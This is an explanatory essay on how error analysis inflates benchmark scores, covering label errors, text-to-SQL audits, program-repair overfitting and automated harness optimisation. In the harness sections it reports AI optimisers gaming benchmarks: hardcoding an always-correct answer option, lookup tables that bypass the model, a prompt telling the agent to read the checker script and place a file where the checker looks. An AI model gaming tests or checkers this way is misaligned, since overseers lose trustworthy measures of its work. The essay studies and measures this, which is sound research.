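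Such habits differ between datasets. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (2020) notes that some older datasets introduce "dataset conventions" absent from Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) rewrote the gold queries into one uniform structure to compare systems across several datasets. It separately corrected hundreds of mistakes.

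In most of these pairs, the texts differ as well as the rules. Lamarche and Langlais (2024), in *BenchIE^FL*, changed only the rules. They took the 300 sentences of BenchIE, a benchmark for listing the facts that a sentence expresses, and relabelled them under new guidelines. One sentence reports that a record came out "on Marc's own label, Frazzy Frog Music". The original annotators recorded almost no facts that a reader has to infer, but the new rules include the inferred fact that Marc's label is Frazzy Frog Music. Partly for this reason, the number of distinct facts rose from 1,354 to 1,798. If a system lists inferred facts, the same output will lose precision on the old labels and gain recall on the new ones.

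### Label errors and new kinds of input

A label error is a gold label that is wrong under the dataset's own rules. *CleanCoNLL* (2023) gives an example from CoNLL-2003, in which "William Hill" is labelled as a person although the text refers to the company. *Named Entity Recognition* (2019) gives an example that can be recognised only by comparison with the rest of the dataset. In "Finance Minister Eduardo Aninat", the annotators marked "Finance" as an organisation. Elsewhere they left ministries unmarked when they were part of someone's role, so the label is an error in this dataset, even though marking "Finance" might be a fine convention.

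Label errors are hard to separate from conventions when annotators often break a rule. The guidelines of OntoNotes, a large collection of labelled text, tell annotators to mark only "White House" in "the White House". *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) reports that many of the gold labels include "the" anyway. These are label errors by the definition, but a system that includes "the" may well score better on new OntoNotes items than one that follows the written rule. A developer who studies the system's errors could therefore mistake the violation for the convention.

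Annotators also meet cases that no rule covers yet. In Ng's spreadsheet for the cat detector, one image marked "mislabeled" has the comment "Drawing of a cat; not a real cat." If the team had already decided that drawings don't count, the label is an error. If nobody had thought about drawings, the label was a defensible guess, and the team needs a convention. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) met similar cases when they relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They expected to fix the guidelines in advance, but kept having to revise them when annotators asked, for example, whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face.

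The kind of input can also change while the labeling rule stays the same. Ng's cat detector failed on blurry phone pictures, but a cat in a blurry picture is still a cat. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* made this kind of change on purpose, rewording questions from Spider so that they no longer named the database columns and keeping the gold queries as they were. A system that does worse on the reworded questions therefore has trouble with the wording, and the annotators' habits can't explain the drop.

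Many comparisons change both the label definitions and the kind of text. *Beyond Boundaries* (2024) collected 54 named-entity datasets, trained a model on the location labels of one dataset and tested it on others. The paper interprets the low scores as a sign that the datasets define locations differently. Some of the loss may instead come from differences in the kind of text, because the datasets span 16 domains.

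The ImageNet relabelling comes closer to isolating what a system has learned from one dataset's labels, because the images stayed the same. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Under the new labels, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points for general multimodal language models and by 0.05 to 1.2 points for image classifiers trained on ImageNet's own training labels. On images with a single object class where the old and new labels agree, EVA-02, one of these classifiers, was right 96.9% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 80.9% of the time. On the 2,763 single-class images where the labels disagree, GPT-5.4 did better, with 46.1% against 35.6% for EVA-02.

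The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 had learned the patterns of the original labelling, including its mistakes, from other images in the same collection. Such a gain persists on new items from the same source but shrinks under better labels. Annotators saw suggestions from models while they worked, including models of GPT-5.4's type, and Volkov and colleagues admit that this may have influenced some labels. That influence would have to be strong to explain the whole reversal.

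### A worked example

In this invented example, a system gets 400 of the 500 items in dataset A right, or 80%. The developer reads the 100 errors and writes fixes that raise the score to 440, or 88%. The gain of 40 is net of a few items that the fixes broke. Of these 40 items, 15 come from improvements that would help under any convention, 15 from rules that match A's conventions, and 10 from patches for particular items. Dataset B covers the same task, but its annotators settled the disputed cases the other way.

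| Part of the gain | Items on A | Points on A | Points on fresh items from A's source | Points on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Convention-specific | 15 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Item-specific | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The two columns on the right show the results expected if the situations behind the transferable gain are as common in the new data as in A, and the patches for single items do nothing elsewhere. The 2-point loss occurs if the convention rules change the system's answer on 2% of B's items, all of which it used to get right by B's standard.

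The developer who reports 8 points therefore overstates the gain on A's source by 2 points and the gain on B by 7. The gain drops by 5 points, from 6 on A's source to 1 on B, because the convention-specific gain of 3 points disappears and A's rules lose 2 points on B. Because of that loss, the 1-point gain on B understates the transferable gain. The same fixes would gain 3 points on a dataset where the disputed cases never come up.

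Label errors can affect any of these rows. An isolated wrong label leads to an item-specific gain that can come from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose all 10 of the item-specific items had wrong gold labels and the system's original answers were correct. The developer trusted the labels and wrote patches that made the system give the wrong answers. Against corrected labels, the system would have gone from 410 right to 430, a gain of 4 points instead of 8.

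A mistake that annotators repeat throughout a dataset has the same effect as a convention. In BIRD, another text-to-SQL benchmark, some questions come with a hint that grades 1 through 12 means "K-12", although K-12 includes kindergarten. A system that adopts this reading will score better on other BIRD questions with the same hint, but will give wrong enrolment figures to anyone who asks about grades 1 to 12. The reading is hard to defend, so it isn't a convention by the definition used here. The gain from learning it still belongs in the convention-specific row, because the same change that improves results on data from that source makes them worse elsewhere.

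Correcting labels can also raise the score without any change to the system. If the developer corrects 20 of A's labels in the system's favour and compares the new score with the old 80%, 4 points of the difference come from the corrected labels. To measure the effect of a fix, the developer has to score the old and new systems on the same labels.

### The audit of two text-to-SQL benchmarks

Jin and Zhu measured how common label errors are in BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, and how much they matter. They audited 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose gold queries are public. The audit had three steps:

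1. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model tested each gold query against the database, one check at a time, and wrote a report.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every question that the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement.
3. They searched the same databases for further cases of the faults they had found. For BIRD they also added 161 faulty questions from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

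They found faults in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider questions (62.8%). Many questions had more than one:

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 |
| Query rests on a misreading of the database | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with any fault | 263 | 76 |

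These rates may overstate label errors, because an ambiguous question can have a defensible gold query. But at least 185 of the BIRD questions (37%) and 58 of the Spider questions (48%) have a plain mistake. The French Grand Prix question is ambiguous and also has a mistake. Whether to return a name or an ID is a matter of convention, but the gold query sorts lap times as text instead of numbers, which can put them in the wrong order.

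To measure how the faults affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected 48 of them. They changed the gold query in 41 cases and rewrote the question in 19. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower, and on average a system moved five places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh.

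The systems' rankings on the original and corrected versions had a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. With 16 systems that figure is imprecise, and the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. The sample of 100 questions is also small, with each question worth one point. But the ranking on the uncorrected 100 agreed well with the ranking on the whole development set (0.85), so an unrepresentative sample doesn't explain the change in ranking.

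Jin and Zhu point out that researchers use BIRD's development set for their own error analysis, and one recurring fault in it shows what they might learn. In SQL, a count includes duplicates unless the query contains the word DISTINCT. In five of the 100 sampled questions, the annotators had wrongly left it out and CHESS had correctly put it in, so all five counted as failures. The obvious remedy to a developer reading them would be to tell the system to stop writing DISTINCT. That rule could raise the score on these 100 questions by up to 5 points, but it would make CHESS worse at counting. SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for this task, had made the annotators' mistake on two of the same questions. It lost those points when Jin and Zhu corrected the gold queries, and its overall score fell from 56% to 52%.

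The audit can't show that the leading systems fell because their developers had fitted them to BIRD's faults. Systems at the top of any ranking tend to fall when the labels change, even without such fitting, because some of them were there by luck.

### Correcting only the labels of the failures

A developer who corrects only the wrong labels found among the errors biases the score upward, as Ng warns, because the wrong labels among the successes remain. Suppose set A has 25 wrong labels, 20 among its 100 errors and 5 among its 400 successes. Correcting only the 20 gives a score of 420 out of 500, or 84%. Correcting all 25 gives 415, or 83%.

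The BIRD experiment suggests that the bias can be much larger. When Jin and Zhu corrected the 100 questions, the average system went from wrong to right on 16.4 of them and from right to wrong on 8.0, a net improvement of 8.4 points. Someone who rechecked only the failures would have missed the 8.0 and reported about twice the true improvement. The comparison is rough because the corrections changed some questions as well as gold queries, and some systems then gave different answers.

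Selective correction also happens in published research. *Are LLMs Better than Reported* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) combined four language models, including GPT-4, into one judge and ran it on 160 items from each of four datasets about factual consistency. Two experts relabelled the items where the judge disagreed with the original label, without seeing either the judge's answer or the original label. The original label was wrong for 6% to 21% of all items, depending on the dataset, or 28% to 62% of the disagreements. A large share of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore annotation errors.

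Hiding the answers from the experts kept them from siding with the models, but it did not remove the bias that Ng describes, because nobody relabelled the items where the judge and the original label agreed. Since there were two possible labels, each correction could only turn one of the judge's failures into a success. Nahum and colleagues report that models may perform up to 15% better than the original labels suggest. The label errors are real, but that figure is probably too high.

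Ng's remedy is to check the labels of the successes too. If there are too many to check, the team can use a random sample to estimate how many wrong labels remain. He adds that the team should treat the test set in the same way as the development set, since otherwise it will judge the system by a different standard from the one used for tuning.

### Errors that come from the task

Sometimes neither the system nor the annotator is wrong, because the task leaves room for disagreement. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from this ambiguity. They used four education tasks in which the label is a level on a scale. In one, called Uptake, the annotator rates how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, using three levels.

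They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on 150 items per task, with several styles of prompt and with an automatic method that improves a prompt from 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples. They also gave two education graduate students the same written instructions and a small sample of the items. Neither student had helped to make the gold labels, so where they departed from those labels, Xu and colleagues took the task to be ambiguous. They distinguished answers one level away from the gold label, which they call boundary errors, from answers two or more levels away, which they call conceptual errors. For each type, if humans make the error at rate h and the model at rate m, the part of the model's error that they attribute to the task is

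hm/(h + m),

and they attribute the rest to the model.

GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on every task, but nearly all of the improvement was in errors attributed to the model. Errors attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Better prompts had the same effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting can't remove errors rooted in the task, and that a quick test with a plain prompt shows roughly how much improvement is possible. They also warn that pushing agreement any higher may teach a model to copy the labelers' noise and bias.

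The warning is sound, but the formula produces much of the stability. Suppose humans make boundary errors on 10% of items and the model on 30%. The formula assigns 7.5 points to the task and 22.5 to the model. If a better prompt cuts the model's rate to 20%, the task's part falls only to 6.7, while the model's falls to 13.3. So the formula counts more than 9 of the 10 points as a reduction in the model's own errors, whatever the prompt changed. It would give the same result if the model had only learned from the prompt where this dataset's annotators draw the line between two neighbouring levels.

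The results on Uptake suggest that this may have happened. Prompts tended to help most on the tasks where the students agreed least with the gold labels. If ambiguity set a firm limit on what prompts can do, we would expect the opposite. Human agreement with the gold labels was lowest on Uptake, where prompt optimisation with 200 labelled examples improved results substantially. It was highest on MathDial, which classifies a tutor's moves, and results there improved very little. Xu and colleagues explain that most human errors on Uptake are boundary errors, which examples can help to correct. But two trained readers with the same instructions drew the boundary somewhere else. A prompt that learns the original annotators' boundary from examples has probably made a convention-specific gain, though four tasks are too few to settle the matter.

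Before writing a fix for a failed item, developers can ask someone who hasn't seen the gold label to answer the item from the written instructions alone. If that person gives the same answer as the system, the label is either wrong or based on an unwritten rule, and a fix that makes the system match the label is unlikely to help on anyone else's data.

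## Fixes written by AI agents from failure records

Software can also read the failures, write the fixes and run the test again. Researchers in automated program repair measured the resulting overfitting years before language models could do this work. A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a suite of tests, some of which the program fails, and changes the code until every test passes. In most early evaluations, researchers counted a patch as correct if it passed those same tests.

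Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, judged the patches on different tests. They collected 956 faulty versions of six short C programs that students had submitted in a first programming course. Each program had two suites of 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment specification. The researchers built the other, mostly with a test-generating tool, to cover every branch of a model solution.

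GenProg, one of the tools tested, makes random patches by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program. It recombines the patches that pass the most tests and stops when one passes them all. The median GenProg patch passed all the instructor's tests that had guided it but only 83.3% of the generated suite. The median patch from TSPRepair, which tries single random edits, passed 67% of the generated suite.

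These figures alone don't show that the patches did harm, because the unpatched programs could also fail generated tests. But when a program was nearly right to begin with, both tools were more likely to break generated tests than to fix them. If a program fails only one test in eight, a patch can break much more than it can fix.

The students overfitted too. They repaired their own programs knowing only how many of the instructor's tests each submission passed, and many of their final versions failed generated tests. GenProg's patches were slightly better than the students' on average, but the median student patch was better than the median GenProg patch.

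### How harness optimisation works

Harness optimisation, also called harness evolution, applies this idea to AI agents. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, describe the manual work it replaces. An engineer inspects failed runs and adjusts the prompts and tools by hand, so progress depends on how many runs one person can read. The automatic version works as follows:

1. Run the agent with its starting harness on a set of tasks, and save the scores and a full record of each run.
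2. Let a second agent, the proposer, read the records, look for the causes of failure and write one or more changed harnesses.
3. Run each new harness on the same tasks, and add its scores and records to the files that the proposer can read.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Keep the version with the highest score.

This is automated error analysis. The tasks are a development set, which papers on the subject usually call the search set. The loop combines the causes of inflation described earlier. The proposer is given the full text of every failure, it writes each new version after being given the scores of the earlier ones, and the loop selects the version with the highest score.

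Score inflation is easier to measure when an AI agent writes the fixes than when a person does. A developer can't forget the errors and start again, and may not remember which email prompted which fix. An automated optimiser saves every version, and researchers can rerun each one, switch off single parts, or repeat the whole search with different tasks.

### Splitting a gain by its causes

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, build two control versions to divide the gain on the search tasks among three possible causes: overfitting, extra computation, and real improvement of the harness.

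One control gives the starting harness as much computation as the optimised harness uses. An optimised harness may, for instance, ask the model the same question ten times and take the most common answer. This often raises the score, but the starting harness could do the same without any optimisation. Ding and colleagues therefore also run the starting harness ten times on each task and combine the answers by a vote or another rule that suits the task.

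The other control is the optimised harness with its shortcuts disabled. An AI agent reads the code, prompts and run records to find shortcuts that exploit how the benchmark was made, such as constant answers, lookup tables, rules that match particular strings, or thresholds fitted to the search tasks. It disables each one with the smallest change it can. A human reviewer checks both controls.

Let S be the score on the search tasks, H₀ the starting harness, H₁ the optimised harness, Hc the control with matched computation and Hn the control without shortcuts. Then

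T = S(Hc) − S(H₀)

O = S(H₁) − S(Hn)

G = S(Hn) − S(Hc)

T is the gain that extra computation alone would have produced, O is the gain attributed to overfitting, and G is the rest of the total gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀). The agent may miss a shortcut, so O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on the improvement that would carry over to other tasks.

In one result from Ding and colleagues, the optimised harness for a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified than the starting harness did, a gain of 27.1 points. They attribute 3 of these tasks (23%) to overfitting, 3 (23%) to computation and 7 (54%) to neither. The overfitting came from a warning that the harness gave whenever a patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more. The proposer had taken these limits from the search runs, where successful patches were short. The optimised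 harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the starting harness. To match this, Ding and colleagues gave the starting harness three attempts at each task instead of two, and it solved 3 more tasks.

### What the attribution found

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of optimiser, model and benchmark. The three optimisers were Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness code; SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions; and AHE, which edits prompts, tools and memory. The 11 models ranged from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Claude Opus 4.8. The gain on the search tasks was statistically significant in 21 of the 25 combinations. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

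The averages for each benchmark, calculated from their published results, are very different:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
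| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 gains, and a study with more software tasks would have found much less overfitting. CREATE's score rewards a large pool of good answers, and one optimised harness simply made 20 model calls for each item.

The most extreme case is in ALFWorld, where an agent receives tasks such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, Meta-Harness expanded the harness code from 66 lines to 503, and success on the search tasks rose from 0% to 100%. The new harness never called the language model. It had a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and a fixed recipe for each type of task.

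Ding and colleagues had kept some types of task and some rooms out of the search set, but this program still solved 93.3% of the held-out games. They suspect that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, had already learned about this popular benchmark in training. If so, contamination can reach a harness through the model that writes it, even when the model that runs inside it was never trained on the benchmark.

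Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the purpose. The program solves ALFWorld games quickly and almost perfectly, which is enough if the goal is only to solve them. But its results don't show whether the harness makes a small model better at household tasks, because the model did none of the work.

The attribution does not account for the luck involved in keeping the highest-scoring version. When the audit finds no shortcut to disable, the optimised harness and its control are the same, so any luck in the harness's score is counted in G. The significance test compares that version with the starting harness without correcting for how it was chosen.

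This may explain two odd results on SWE-bench Verified. Optimised harnesses for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 4 and 6 more of the 48 search tasks than the starting harness, and Ding and colleagues found no overfitting or extra computation in either. But both did worse than the starting harness on 50 held-out tasks.

### The answer option that was always correct

Some LiveMath questions include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and is the gold answer in all 21. A program that did nothing but pick this option whenever it appeared would score 60% on the search set.

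All three optimisers found this out. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the option's wording and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt told the model to treat it as the default answer. AHE told the model to choose it whenever a stronger true statement exists. AHE's harness, running Claude Opus 4.8, gained 48.6 points on the search questions, and Ding and colleagues attribute the whole gain to overfitting.

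A held-out set from the same source doesn't expose the shortcut, because its questions follow the same pattern. The option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is again always correct. Qwen3.5-0.8B's optimised harness answered all 53 correctly without calling the model. With the same harness, the model got only 22 of the other 71 right, or 31%, so the overall test score was about 60%.

This kind of gain behaves like the convention-specific gain described earlier. It is easy to miss in a report that gives only the held-out scores before and after optimisation, because the second score really is higher.

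Leaving out ALFWorld, the optimised harnesses improved less on held-out tasks than on the search tasks in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as much in 8. In 4 of the 15, the optimised harness did worse on held-out tasks than the harness it started from.

### Choosing by validation score

A common safeguard is to set aside a validation set, whose failures the proposer never reads, and keep the version that scores best on it. Ding and colleagues tested this in the 16 combinations that used Meta-Harness. From the validation set, the proposer saw only each version's overall score. At the end, they ran the version with the best search score and the version with the best validation score on the held-out tasks.

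Choosing by validation score improved the held-out result in 10 of the 16 combinations and worsened it in 6. On average, it added 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, 8.0 on ALFWorld and 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered the result on CREATE.

Two features of the validation set explain the small improvement on LiveMath. It has the same always-correct option, so a harness that exploits this does better there too. It also has only 18 questions, each worth 5.6 points, so chance can easily decide between two similar versions. SWE-bench Verified had only slightly more, with 24 validation tasks.

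Ding and colleagues also report that in 14 of the 16 combinations, the version chosen by validation score gained less on held-out tasks than the other version had gained on the search tasks. This is weaker evidence against validation than it seems, because a validation set can help an optimiser pick a better harness from those the proposer has written even though it doesn't correct inflated search scores.

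A validation score can also help decide when to stop. *EMHO* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and handle objects, describes several runs in which later rounds maintained or raised the search score while the held-out score levelled off or fell. It reports that the resulting harnesses still beat the starting harness on held-out tasks, so overfitting had erased only part of the gain.

### What 34 tasks can resolve

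In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks like complete overfitting. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works at a computer's command line, into 45 for search, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. AHE optimised a harness for each of three models on the search tasks, and the researchers kept the version with the best validation score.

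On the 34 test tasks, the three models averaged 63.2% with both the starting harness and the optimised one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the optimiser is prone to severe overfitting.

Overfitting of that kind requires a gain on the search tasks that then disappears, and AHE's other results suggest that the gain was very small. In a separate experiment, AHE used all 89 tasks both for search and for the final score. With one attempt per task, the agent's average success rose from 67.6% to 69.7%.

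The same experiment produced a much higher figure, 79.0%, by counting a task as solved if any of five successive harness versions solved it. Most of that increase comes from having five attempts. When Wang and colleagues ran the starting harness five times on each task, without optimisation, it reached 82.0% by the same count. This comparison, the strongest result in their paper, serves the same purpose as the matched-computation control in *Harness-Delta Attribution*.

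The test set is also too small to detect a gain of 2 points. With three models, 34 tasks and two runs, there are 204 pairs of attempts to compare. Suppose the old and new harnesses give different outcomes in 20% of the pairs, whether through a real effect or luck. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.20/204) ≈ 3.1 points,

and a 95% interval around zero extends about 6 points each way. The true interval is probably wider, because the three models attempted the same 34 tasks and their results are not independent. A gain of 2 points would fit this result, and so would a loss of 2 points. To bring the standard error down to 1 point would take about 2,000 pairs.

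The experiment rules out a large gain, such as 10 points, that carries over to new tasks for this optimiser on this benchmark. It provides little evidence about how much of a small gain would carry over.

### A prompt with lessons about particular tasks

In a study by the company RELAI, the overfitting is visible in the text of the fixes. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) optimised an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, then scored it on those 12 and 10 new tasks combined. All three work for RELAI, which makes one of the three optimisers they compared, RELAI-VCL. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 and attempted every task twice.

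| Harness | 12 search tasks | All 22 tasks | 10 new tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% |

The last column follows from the other two, and for RELAI-VCL it agrees with the 65.0% that the paper reports.

GEPA is an optimiser that, in this study, could change only the prompt. During the search the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103. The additions include lessons that name three of the 12 tasks and give file paths, error messages and steps for each. One lesson, for a task to set up a web server, is to read the script that checks the answer and put a file called hello.html in a particular folder, because an earlier attempt failed when the checker could not find the page. This lesson is no use for any other task and comes close to storing the answer.

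GEPA's agent scored higher than the starting agent on the search tasks but lower on all 22 tasks together, with 24 successes in 44 attempts against 25. On the 10 new tasks alone, it succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts and the starting agent in 10. Both gaps could be due to chance, so the scores are weak evidence of overfitting, but the prompt itself leaves little doubt. After another round of search on all 22 tasks, the prompt grew to 195 lines, with lessons about two more named tasks, and the score rose to 72.7%.

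Meta-Harness, which edited code, made more general repairs. It improved how the harness detects that a command has finished, and it stopped badly formed requests from the model from failing silently. Neither change is specific to any one task. On the search tasks, the resulting agent succeeded in 16 of 24 attempts, against 15 for the starting agent. On the new tasks, it succeeded in 14 of 20, against 10. The search score was a poor guide to which of the two sets of fixes would be more useful.

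RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that this rule also filters out narrow shortcuts, though they present this as an interpretation, not a general law. Their product did best on the 22 tasks, both before and after the additional search. Before that search, it led Meta-Harness by 32 successes to 30, but Meta-Harness was ahead by one on the new tasks alone.

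The changes that RELAI-VCL made may also be less general than the paper suggests. They include a step that looks for a checking script before the agent declares a task finished, and the later version searches for one in a "/tests" folder. Benchmark tasks always have some kind of checker, but many jobs that customers would give an agent do not.

In *RRSI*, a critic agent reads each proposed change before the candidate runs and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Xia and colleagues screen changes before scoring them so that a candidate containing such details never gets an inflated score that would lead later rounds to build on it. GEPA's lesson about the web server would presumably fail this screening. A patch-size limit like the one on SWE-bench Verified would be harder to catch, since it reads like ordinary engineering advice.

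### Optimistic validation scores on a hidden test

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, tests how well language models optimise harnesses. It divides each benchmark into three parts. The optimiser sees full run records for the development tasks but only an overall score for the validation tasks, and it may go through each of these parts at most four times. After the search ends, a server scores its final choice on the test tasks, so the optimiser cannot see that score while searching.

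Ursekar and colleagues tested five models as optimisers in three coding tools and on four benchmarks, running each combination three times, for 180 runs in total. The optimiser looked at a validation score in 162 of these runs. In 115 of those 162 (71%), the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score the optimiser had seen. This would happen about half the time if the validation scores were unbiased and the validation and test tasks were equally hard.

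The validation tasks may be easier than the test tasks, and Ursekar and colleagues claim only that the best visible score is optimistic. They can't say how much of that optimism comes from picking the top scorer. Either way, a developer who reports the best validation score of a search makes the same mistake.

The hidden test does not separate better design from extra computation. In one run that the paper describes step by step, Claude Opus 5 optimised a harness for answering questions about documents. Several later versions of the harness mainly raised the number of parallel attempts at each question, from three to four, then five, then six. More attempts can raise the test score as well as the validation score, so the measured gain would be real but would require more computation.

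The gains also depended strongly on the starting harness:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Share of the remaining gap that optimisers closed |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions for general assistants) | 0% | 31% |
| GAIA | 47.5% | 16% |
| GAIA | 59.6% | 2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24.1% | 13% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 38.0% | 2% |

A formula in Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), *TransHarness*, helps to explain why good systems are hard to improve. If a system solves a share p of the tasks, and the changes repair a share r of its failures and break a share q of its successes, the gain is

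(1 − p)r − pq.

Suppose the changes repair 30% of the failures. A system that solves 60% of the tasks gains 12 points from the repairs, so the changes raise its score unless they break at least 20% of its successes. A system that solves 90% gains 3 points, and breaking 3.3% of its successes cancels the gain. The programs in the 2015 repair study that already passed most of their tests were like the second system.

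As the starting system improves, the inflation from picking the best of several versions shrinks more slowly than the room for improvement. On 100 tasks, the standard error of a score is 4.9 points at 60% and 3 points at 90%. Luck can therefore account for a larger part of the measured gain when the starting system is good, which is also when developers are most likely to be trying to gain the last few points.

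### Gains that held up

Some harness optimisation produces lasting improvements. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, shortcuts and computation left most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified unexplained. The clearest example is Qwen3-30B, which gained 33.3 points on the search tasks (16 of 48). Ding and colleagues attribute 6% of this gain to extra computation and none to overfitting. The main change was a check that detects when the harness has failed to read the model's intended action from its reply. The check does not depend on the benchmark's particular bugs, and the gain carried over to the held-out tasks.

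In the harness for Qwen3-4B, the useful part was a message that tells the model when a command has not changed any file, so that it doesn't submit an edit it never made. A human engineer reading the same run records could have written either repair. Both correct a fault in the harness that can affect any task.

Larger held-out gains come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization*. Their optimiser keeps a linked record of what it has observed, how it explains the observation, which change it tried and what happened. They chose the final harness by validation score alone and looked at the test results only after the search had finished. With GPT-5 mini as the model, average success over three runs rose as follows:

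- from 45.7% to 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified
- from 35.6% to 44.4% on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps
- from 17.6% to 29.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0

The percentages on Terminal-Bench fit a test set of 34 tasks, so a gain of 11.8 points would be 4 tasks. That is fairly few, but all three results were gains, and a held-out gain of 14.3 points on software bugs agrees with what Ding and colleagues found on the same benchmark. These systems also had plenty of room to improve, since GPT-5 mini is a small model and solved fewer than half of the tasks on every benchmark with its starting harness.

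The critic in *RRSI* may also help with more capable systems. With Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of legal tasks, the optimised harness gained 1.1 points on the 120 search tasks and 2.3 on 40 held-out ones. Each gain alone is too small to distinguish from chance, but there is no sign of the usual drop from search tasks to held-out tasks.

### When the single task is the aim

All these comparisons assume that the harness will face new tasks, but sometimes it won't. Wang and colleagues, whose split on Terminal-Bench showed no gain, also tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. An agent has to work out each game's rules and goals by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a human.

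In one condition, the agent kept the same harness and used what it had learned to play better. In the other, it could also rewrite its own memory, instructions and tools during each game. The agent had 2,000 actions per game in both conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 with the changing one, and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1 and 38.2. Agents wrote tools to compare two successive screenshots or mark a route, for example.

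The advantage was smaller on five longer games from the EdgeBench benchmark, where each agent had 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.7 against 48.3, and GPT-5.4 scored 49.8 against 45.9. The researchers counted the best score an agent reached at any point in a run, which favours luck, but under both conditions.

A tool that works only in one game is an extreme item-specific gain, but it is what the player needs here. The game gives feedback throughout, and the score measures success in that same game, so the tool doesn't have to work in others. The scores would be a poor guide to how well a single harness would work in games the agent has not yet played, because the agent fitted each harness to one game.

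## Detecting the inflation with data from the same source

A developer can check for item-specific gain without a new dataset by leaving some of the labelled items unread and testing the fixes on them. Those items had no influence on the wording of the fixes.

### Reading one part and scoring the rest

Ng gives the example of a development set of 5,000 images on which the system makes errors on 20%, or about 1,000, which is more than most people will examine. He advises the team to pick 500 images at random, which should contain about 100 errors, and to examine only the errors in that sample. He calls these 500 images the Eyeball set. The other 4,500 form the Blackbox set, which the team scores automatically and never looks at. If the Eyeball score rises much faster than the Blackbox score, the team has overfitted the Eyeball set and should replace it with images from the Blackbox set or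 newly labelled ones.

The split has to be random. If the two sets come from different sources, a gap in scores may only mean that one set is harder or different. With a random split, the gap comes from overfitting or chance.

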